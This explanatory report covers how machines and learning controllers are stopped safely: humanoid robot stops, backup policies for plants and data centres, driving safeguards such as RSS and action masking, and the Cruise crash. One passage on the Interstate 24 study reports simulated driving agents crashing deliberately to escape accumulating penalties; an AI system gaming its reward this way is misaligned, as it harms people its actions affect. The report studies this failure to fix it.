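Unlike an arm bolted to the floor, a two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it slows down, and a chemical plant may need hours to reach a resting state. Designers have to plan how each one stops and when it is safe to cut the power.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Industrial standards sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes them for a fixed arm. In a category 0 stop, the arm loses power immediately and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm slows down along its path under power and loses power once it stops. In a category 2 stop, the arm stops under control and the power stays on. According to Schneider Electric, under the standard for emergency stops, the choice of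 category depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

| Category | Motor power | Fixed arm | Two-legged robot in mid-stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes hold the joints | Falls |
| 1 | Cut after the stop | Halts on its path, then brakes hold it | Can slow down safely, but must end in a posture it can hold without power |
| 2 | Stays on | Halts, and the motors hold it | Can stand still for as long as its balance controller works |

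Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop can make a walking robot more dangerous than the hazard that triggered it.

A rough calculation shows how little time there is. If the robot is treated as a rigid pole that pivots at its feet, with its centre of mass at height l, a small lean θ₀ grows as

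$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With l at 1 m, a lean of 3 degrees reaches 30 in just under a second. A real robot's knees would also fold.

Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and stands nearly six feet (1.8 m) tall (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.9 m would release about 1,100 joules. The limit for blunt contact with a person's chest is 1.6 joules, so even 1% of the energy from the fall would be about seven times that limit. The robot could land on anyone within about 1.8 m.

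To stop without falling, a walking robot needs power for at least one more step. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed v comes to rest if it puts its foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

$$x = v\sqrt{l/g}$$

At 1 m/s, that distance is 32 cm. At 2 m/s, it is 64 cm, which may be too far for one step, in which case the robot needs several. It also needs clear floor to step on.

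### How Digit's emergency stop developed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication with the controller failed, which created a new hazard.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced that the next version of its robot Digit had a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, that could step in if the main system made a bad decision. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors now keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over. The same stop takes effect if communication is lost.

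The safety controller meets performance level d, the second highest of five reliability levels. According to heise online, this level allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The rating covers the control equipment, so it does not measure how often the robot keeps its balance after the controller triggers a stop.

Agility did not think these measures were enough to protect people nearby, and kept its robots behind barriers. At a trade show in May 2025, its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, told Tech Briefs (2025) that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning safe to share a space with people when the robot and the people don't handle the same objects. She said wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by never touching anything, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things.

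### Digit 5 sits down

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) introduced the first Digit intended to work without barriers. According to the announcement, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You* (2026), the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Its response depends on what kind of human presence it detects. A computer on the robot runs the detection software, an independent safety controller backs it up, and lights and sounds warn people before the robot moves.

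Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it has a shorter distance to fall. It may also give the robot a posture it can hold without power, which a category 1 stop requires and standing cannot provide. But sitting down takes time. If it takes two seconds and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the person covers 3.2 m, so the robot must detect them at least 5 m away to be seated before they come within 1.8 m. If someone steps out from behind a rack 3 m away, the robot cannot sit down in time. It would have to move more cautiously near blind corners, or step back first.

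The public evidence that Digit 5 does this reliably appears to consist of company statements and a promotional video. The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours and work at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). But the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about encounters with people. They are also too few to confirm performance level d, because a controller with the highest dangerous failure rate permitted at that level would average only 0.065 dangerous failures in 65,000 hours.

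Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier Digit passed a field evaluation at an e-commerce warehouse, carried out by an outside test laboratory that the US workplace safety agency recognises. The company does not name the laboratory, and such evaluations apply only to the site where they are done. Agility has also joined an inspection laboratory run by NVIDIA, but NVIDIA supplies the computer that runs Digit 5's human detection, so it has an interest in the outcome.

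Agility's chairman, Damion Shelton, told a US Senate subcommittee that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). For Digit 5, useful data would include how often the detector misses a person, how long the robot takes to sit down, and how often it falls while sitting down. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. A factory with flat floors could avoid much of the problem by choosing a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

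### A standard for robots that have to balance

Existing standards do not fully cover robots like Digit. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

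ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It applies to any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a robot in a shop or home would need to meet other standards. A second part will cover complete installations.

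ISO's public summary sets out the scope but not the required limits or tests. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. That would allow a robot to sit, kneel or step away, as long as the result is safe. It is difficult to define a pass-or-fail test that works for all these responses. MIT Technology Review reported that a study group of the engineering association IEEE identified stability as the main safety concern for humanoids. According to The Robot Report, the group wanted standards to cover stability measurements, test methods and behaviour during a fall, among other things.

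By mid-2026, the standard was a committee draft under review and still had to pass an ISO-wide vote. Novanta says work began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gave an estimate of completion within four years. Agility plans early access to Digit 5 for mid-2027 and wider availability later that year, so the first customers will probably have to assess the robot before the standard is published. Agility also helps to lead the US work on the standard, which brings in practical experience but gives a manufacturer influence over the rules for its own product.

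Europe plans to adopt the same text, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. China is preparing mandatory rules. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on planned national standards, including for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*).

### Processes that run for weeks

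A humanoid needs a few seconds to reach a safe posture. A turbine that shuts down suddenly from full load cools unevenly, which strains the metal. A chemical reactor may keep producing heat after its pumps stop.

Data centres have even less time. Suppose servers give off 1 megawatt of heat in a hall containing 2,000 m³ of air, or about 2,400 kg. Warming that air by one degree takes about 2.4 megajoules. If the cooling stops while the servers keep running, the air warms by 10 degrees in about 24 seconds, although the racks and walls would slow this by absorbing some of the heat.

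In such systems the backup policy usually keeps the process running. A conventional controller or an operator takes over from the learner, returns the plant to a familiar condition, and then begins a gradual shutdown if necessary.

### Grading actions by danger

Hans and colleagues set out this approach for a learning agent in 2008, using their simulated gas turbine. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ that stands for damage. The other grades depend on where an action may lead:

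- A supercritical action may lead to a state from which no policy can reliably prevent damage.
- A critical action may lead to a state where damage is still avoidable, but where a wrong choice could make it unavoidable.
- A safe action carries neither risk.

The turbine at a fuel level of 0.85 and a humming of 0.98 shows why the agent needs these grades. The table gives the outcome of each possible next action if the agent then cuts the fuel by 0.05 at every step.

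| Next action | Humming one step later | What happens afterwards | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease fuel | 1.57 | Humming peaks at about 5.7, then dies down | Critical |
| Keep fuel | 1.67 | Humming passes the damage threshold within six more steps | Supercritical |
| Increase fuel | 1.76 | Humming passes the damage threshold on the fourth step | Supercritical |

Waiting just one step makes damage certain, even though the humming at the next step differs by only 0.1 from what it would be after the safe choice.

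To recognise such actions in advance, the agent learns a safety function. This estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then hands over to the backup policy π_b:

$$R_{\min}(s,a) = \min\big(r,\ R_{\min}(s', \pi_b(s'))\big)$$

r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Taking the minimum instead of a sum keeps many good steps from outweighing one disaster. The agent may explore an action only if the estimate stays above τ. It works outward from states it already knows and uses the backup policy to return.

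The backup policy can come from an engineer, or the agent can compute one that makes the worst future reward as high as possible. Either way, the safety function learns only from actions the agent has tried, but it has to be accurate for new ones. The simulated turbine also has only two state variables, while a real one has far more, and its sensors may not detect the humming in time.

### A distillation column in Japan

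Chemical plants have mostly avoided this problem by training the agent outside the plant. Yokogawa Electric, a maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning controller run part of a plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. The controller had learned on a simulator of the plant, using an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed.

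The controller adjusted valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had failed to handle disturbances from changes in the weather, so operators had been setting the valves by hand. If the new controller failed, they could return to this proven procedure.

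Yokogawa reported that the product met its specification throughout. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after about a year of use. Yokogawa says the controller cut steam consumption by 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from the supplier and cover only one column. They are good evidence that a learned policy can run a continuous process for a long time, but the controller was not exploring in the plant.

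### Exploring in a working data centre

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that explored on a live system. The agent controlled the fans and water valves that cool a server floor at Google. For the first few hours, it varied their settings at random, but only in small steps and within a range chosen to be safe. It used the results to build a simple model of how the settings affect temperature and air pressure, then used the model to plan. It kept conditions within their limits and used the cooling equipment more efficiently than the existing controllers did.

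Exploration was possible here because a small change to a valve has a small, gradual effect, which leaves time to reverse it. A walking robot that tries a slightly different step may have less than a second to correct it.

Google described a larger system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings again before applying them. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the site would return smoothly to its ordinary rules. Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data.

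Savings were smaller in commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies that cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The agent had to learn largely from records of the existing controller, which had rarely used unusual settings, so the records held little information about the actions that might save the most energy.

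## How can a learning driver be kept from causing a crash?

A car at 30 m/s leaves far less time to correct a mistake than a cooling system does, and other drivers partly determine whether the car crashes. Engineers have limited driving agents mainly by using a formula for how much room the car must leave, or by repeatedly calculating everywhere that other road users could go during the drive. Like the safeguards for robot arms, both methods work regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

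### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. RSS turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others, into equations. It starts from five rules that a driving instructor might give:

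- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS considers the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, may even be speeding up during that time, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

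$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. ρ is the response time, and a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during it. b_min is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards, and b_max is the most that the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers about 15 m before it brakes, reaching 31 m/s, and another 96 m while braking. The front car stops in 56 m. The gap must therefore be at least about 55 m, or 1.8 seconds at 30 m/s.

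If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must not exceed the acceleration a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, much as Bastani did for safety filters, that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the proof for motion along a lane.

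In traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how easily a well-meant new rule could create a conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

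The proof also depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 m. A rear car that started 55 m behind and responded as slowly as the formula allows would hit it at about 11 m/s. Preventing this crash would require a gap of 66 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 111 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally under such assumptions. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

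RSS limits the car's decisions but does not correct sensing errors. A car that fails to detect a motorcycle can keep a safe distance from the lorry beyond it and still hit the motorcycle. Mobileye's proposal therefore calls for at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object.

### Causing a crash and being in one

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles on all sides. If one swerves towards it, the car may have no room to avoid a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no driving policy can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash unless it stays parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by other road users.

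Keeping a learning driver from causing a crash requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and points out that what counts as aggressive depends on the society. There would be no crashes if every car obeyed the RSS rules and the assumptions behind them held, but some drivers on real roads will break the rules.

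The fifth rule applies in that case. If a van runs a red light, the car must brake or swerve into an empty lane, even though the car has the right of way, but it must not swerve into a cyclist. If neither braking nor a safe swerve can prevent the collision, the van's driver is responsible, but the people in the car may be just as badly hurt.

Judging a learner only by the crashes it is to blame for also misses crashes it helps bring about. The following-distance rule puts the duty on the car behind, so an agent that often brakes sharply for no reason could be hit from behind repeatedly without breaking that rule. Its designer would need to count all collisions, including those that are other drivers' fault.

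### A verified escape path

RSS compares distances with a formula, while online verification checks the car's planned path as it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are too many traffic situations for engineers to verify in advance, so the car has to check each new plan on the spot.

The check works much like Thumm and Althoff's shield for robot arms. The verifier adds an escape path, such as braking in lane, to the end of each plan. It approves the plan only if the car's path never overlaps any position another road user could reach. Otherwise, the car follows the last escape path that passed the check. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a similar system in which every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply an escape path.

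The range of positions another car could reach grows quickly. If a car in the next lane could either brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions span 5.5 m after one second, 22 m after two and about 50 m after three. Fraichard observed that these positions eventually fill the whole road.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, reduce this problem by assuming that other road users obey traffic rules. The prediction can then leave out illegal behaviour, such as a car reversing along a motorway. Under this assumption, the autonomous car never causes an accident, a guarantee they call legal safety. If another driver does reverse, the guarantee no longer applies, although the autonomous car may still avoid a collision.

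In tests of the method on critical city situations recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe paths, even when the planner proposing paths ignored other road users. This is encouraging for learning, since an untrained agent may know just as little about traffic.

Althoff and Dolan had demonstrated an earlier version of the idea in test drives of a real car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). But Pek wrote that existing methods were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, and that many offered no alternative when a plan proved unsafe.

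An escape path may end with the car stopped in its lane, which can put other people at risk. Stopping in lane is one form of minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue.

### Lane changes with the unsafe choices removed

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, combined this kind of check with reinforcement learning in 2020. Their agent chose between moving left, moving right and continuing in its lane. Before each choice, the safety layer tested all the options and removed the unsafe ones, a method called action masking. If π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and m(a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, the masked probability is

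$$\pi_m(a) = \frac{m(a)\,\pi(a)}{\sum_{a'} m(a')\,\pi(a')}$$

For example, the policy might assign a probability of 50% to moving left, 20% to moving right and 30% to going straight. If another car could reach the gap on the left, the mask removes that option, and the probabilities rise to 40% for moving right and 60% for going straight. If no option is safe, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance.

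The agent was trained and tested on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways and never drove a real car. In each recording, it took the place of one vehicle and had to drive from that vehicle's starting position to where the vehicle had ended up about 12 seconds later. The ranges in the table come from trying two kinds of neural network.

| Training | Test | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
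|---|---|---|---|
| Without mask | Without mask | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| With mask | With mask | 0% | 75–88% |
| Without mask | With mask | 0% | 87% |
| With mask | Without mask | 23–27% | Much less often than agents trained without it |

The last row shows how dependent an agent can become on its safeguard. Agents trained with the mask crashed in about a quarter of the tests without it, because they had never experienced a dangerous situation in training and so had not learned to avoid one.

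In the third row, adding the mask after ordinary training worked just as well as training with it, whereas the learners in SAFTER and FAITH did better when they trained with the filter. This is probably because the task was simple, with only three choices and few situations that required a lane change. If the agent trains in a simulator, the designer can use whichever order works better, but on a real road the mask has to be in place from the first attempt.

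Masking also made training take about 16 times as long. The agent needed only a third as many steps, but each step took almost 50 times as long because the safety layer had to check every option.

The zero in the table covers only collisions that the agent caused. The recorded cars could not react to the agent, so Krasowski and colleagues excluded cases such as a recorded car hitting it from behind. Their definition of a safe distance is also lenient. It assumes a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and equally hard braking by both cars, so at 30 m/s it requires a gap of only 9.6 m, compared with 55 m in the RSS example. Either distance can support a proof, but the shorter one leaves no room for a rear car with worse brakes or tyres.

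Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff later extended the safety layer to city driving, including intersections, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*.

### Two shields in a driving simulator

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares two other shields. The first predicts the state an action will lead to and blocks the action if that state is unsafe. The second starts from a safe policy and limits how far the agent can depart from it, depending on how safe the current situation is.

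Both shields prevented all collisions during and after training, and the shielded agents drove about as efficiently as an unshielded one, or better. Zoon also found that either made-up experiences or a change to the learning rule could teach the agent to stop proposing actions that the shield would overrule.

The tests used a straight, one-lane road in CARLA, a driving simulator. The road was empty in one scenario and had vehicles to avoid in the other. Nobody cut in or crossed the road, so the tests provide little evidence about the situations in which a shield's predictions are most likely to be wrong.

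### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers tested learned speed controllers on a public motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tried to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb some of this braking instead of passing it to the cars behind. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the experiment the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing such waves.

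The agent learned in a simulator with one lane. The first car replayed a recorded drive on the same motorway, the agent drove behind it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed. The first reward contained only penalties, for fuel use and strong acceleration. The simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. If each step carries a one-point penalty and a crash ends the episode, crashing at step 10 of 50 avoids 40 points in penalties.

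Under Lindner and colleagues' oracle test, these crashes count as side effects because a perfect learner would also have crashed. A second version of the reward gave the agent a point for every step and penalised unsafe gaps, but the crashes continued. They ended with the third version, which also counted the fuel used by all the cars behind and made the agent consider a longer period. Because a stationary car scores well on fuel and acceleration, the researchers also penalised large gaps to keep the agent from stopping.

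Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the safety wrapper around the version that controlled acceleration directly. It overrides the agent and brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap falls to

$$h_{\min} = 6\left[v\left(1 + \frac{4}{30}\right) + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

where v is the car's speed and v_lead is the speed of the car in front. The formula exaggerates the car's own speed slightly. Without this, two cars at the same speed would have a minimum gap of zero. With both at 30 m/s, the minimum is 30 m.

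This wrapper is weaker than RSS. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the agent's car immediately brakes at 3 m/s², they collide after about 3.5 seconds, with the agent's car travelling about 17 m/s faster. The wrapper was adequate for training in ordinary traffic, but it could not guarantee safety in an emergency.

On the motorway, the learned controller could change only two settings of the factory-fitted cruise control in 100 Nissan Rogues, the maximum speed and the following gap. The cruise control still measured the distance to the car ahead and handled the braking. The researchers also kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent average speed. If that average was 40 mph, the controller could choose any setting from 25 to 45 mph.

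These limits were useful because faults occurred. On the first day, engineers tried the learned controller in five cars and found that the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car had stopped completely. Later in the week, some cars registered the wrong direction of travel, and a server that supplied traffic information went offline for about ten minutes. Every car had a person behind the wheel.

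The cruise control offered gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, or 36, 45 and 60 m at 30 m/s. With the braking figures from the RSS example, only the 60 m gap would be safe.

### What the motorway test measured

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway recorded the surrounding traffic. Vehicles close behind a controlled car used less fuel on average than vehicles further back, and their speeds varied less. On the Friday, the calculated spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 m behind.

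Jang and colleagues treat this only as a sign that the cars smoothed the traffic. Nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without these cars, and conditions differed too much between days for a fair comparison. The vehicles close behind them also drove more slowly on average, which may explain part of the fuel saving. The often-quoted 9% improvement in fuel economy comes from a simulation in which 4% of the cars used the controller.

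The test provides even less evidence about crashes. About 100 cars driving for three hours on each of three mornings would total at most 900 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours.

The agent learned its policy in the simulator and did not explore on the motorway. Engineers corrected the surrounding software between test days. The test shows that a learned policy can work in public traffic when an ordinary, proven system controls the brakes.

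### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work still separates exploration from driving. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) presents a method for training a policy beforehand in a simulator and then moving it to a real machine. In its driving task, the agent controls the third car in a line and tries to damp the speed changes of the first, which follows recorded speeds from standard US test cycles. The cars' mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip vary, so the agent has to cope with more than one kind of vehicle.

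Two tests described earlier, of Feng and Sahin's filter and of SOOPER, used remote-controlled cars. Only SOOPER's car explored on the real track.

| Test | Where the learning took place | Vehicle in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Masked lane changes, 2020 | Recorded traffic | Simulated |
| Zoon's shields, 2021 | Simulator | Simulated |
| Interstate 24, 2022 | Simulator | 100 full-size cars |
| Feng and Sahin's filter, 2026 | Before the test | Remote-controlled car |
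| SOOPER, 2026 | Simulator, then the car itself | Remote-controlled race car |

SOOPER's car could hit a tyre without injuring anyone. A car with 1,000 times the mass has 1,000 times the kinetic energy at the same speed, so scaling the experiment up to a full-size car requires more than a larger track.

Comparisons between safeguards are also scarce. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviewed research on masking and found that most studies either used tasks unrelated to driving or applied fixed rules that did not depend on the car's current state. It found no earlier study that compared masks that adapt to the situation in a realistic driving simulator.

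### Mobileye's plan for a learned driver

Mobileye's 2017 proposal also describes how reinforcement learning could fit into a driving system. The learner would choose among manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead or overtaking on the left, instead of exact accelerations. A learned function would estimate the long-term value of each manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the car would then never have to examine more than 10,000 possible paths at a time, however far ahead it planned.

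RSS would limit the learner's choices just as it would any other planner's. If the learner rated overtaking highest but the gap was too small, the car would have to stay behind. A mistake about which manoeuvre saves time would therefore not cause a crash, provided that the sensors and the assumptions about braking were right.

This is a design, not a record of how Mobileye's cars learned to drive. To judge a deployed system, an outsider would need to know which decisions a learned policy makes, whether that policy changes while the car is in service, and how often a separate safeguard overrides it.

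## What harm can a driverless vehicle do by stopping?

Most backup policies for a car end by stopping it, and the safety proofs built on them assume that a stationary car is harmless. Although a stationary car can no longer hit anyone, other drivers can run into it, and it can block a junction or an ambulance. The last movement before it stops can also injure someone.

The name for this stopped state, "minimal risk condition", is misleading. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for automated fallback manoeuvres, describes the state's purpose only as reducing the risk of a crash.

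The manoeuvre that brings the car to this state should achieve the safest possible stop, which is not always the quickest. ISO allows the car to break traffic rules during it, for example by stopping in a traffic lane. Once the manoeuvre begins, the driving system cannot resume normal operation by itself, so the car may stay where it stops until a person deals with it.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or further on

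The simplest stop uses only the brakes, so the car may drift out of its lane if the road bends. ISO originally proposed four other types that use steering as well as brakes, in which the car stops in its lane, in the next lane, on the shoulder or in a parking lane. To reach the shoulder, the software must find the edge of the road and check any lanes it crosses, using sensors that may be the reason for stopping. Driving on to an exit or a depot requires nearly the whole system to keep working for several minutes.

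Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, chose a vehicle's fallback response according to the fault. The table summarises this scheme, based on an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Fault | What the car could still do |
|---|---|
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return to the depot |
| Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
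| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the more exposed the place where the car stops. This matters more on faster roads. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's report, estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. With a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², a driver approaching a stopped car at 30 m/s needs about 139 m to stop, compared with 36 m at 11 m/s (25 mph).

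In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) compare the options on different roads. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, which is a strong reason to try to reach the shoulder. But a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane on the way, or a remote operator guiding it may lose the connection and leave it somewhere worse. The car may also confuse other drivers if it starts to move when they expect it to stay put.

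A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the place. Let m be the chance that moving the car causes a crash, r the chance per minute that someone hits it where it stands, and T the number of minutes until help arrives. While these chances are small, the total risk is about

$$H = m + rT$$

Suppose that moving a damaged car to the roadside carries a 1% risk, and help takes 30 minutes to arrive. If r is 0.1% a minute in a motorway lane, staying there carries a 3% risk, so the car should move, provided the shoulder is much safer. If r is only 0.01% a minute in a 25 mph street, staying carries a 0.3% risk, so the car should stay. These figures are invented, and Kröger and Brettin's comparison also rests on judgement instead of measured crash rates. They examined chains of events in brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants.

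A car that brakes at a junction can create a danger by stopping in another vehicle's path. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses when a turning car can safely stop as quickly as possible while another vehicle drives straight through. Suppose the turning car is travelling at 5 m/s and is 1 m from the other vehicle's lane when a fault occurs. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 1.6 m, with its front in that lane. If it continues at the same speed, it could clear the lane in about two seconds. When the other vehicle is three seconds away, driving on avoids the conflict, but if the car stops, avoiding a collision depends on the other driver braking.

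*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) counts a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle analyses its surroundings, although that analysis can be wrong.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing Market Street in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

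The table gives Exponent's timeline, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
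| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

During the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to make the car either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classed the collision as a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane.

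The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. If either the type of impact had been identified correctly or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Her feet and lower legs were visible throughout to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no sign that broken hardware or a software fault had contributed.

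Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said that the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

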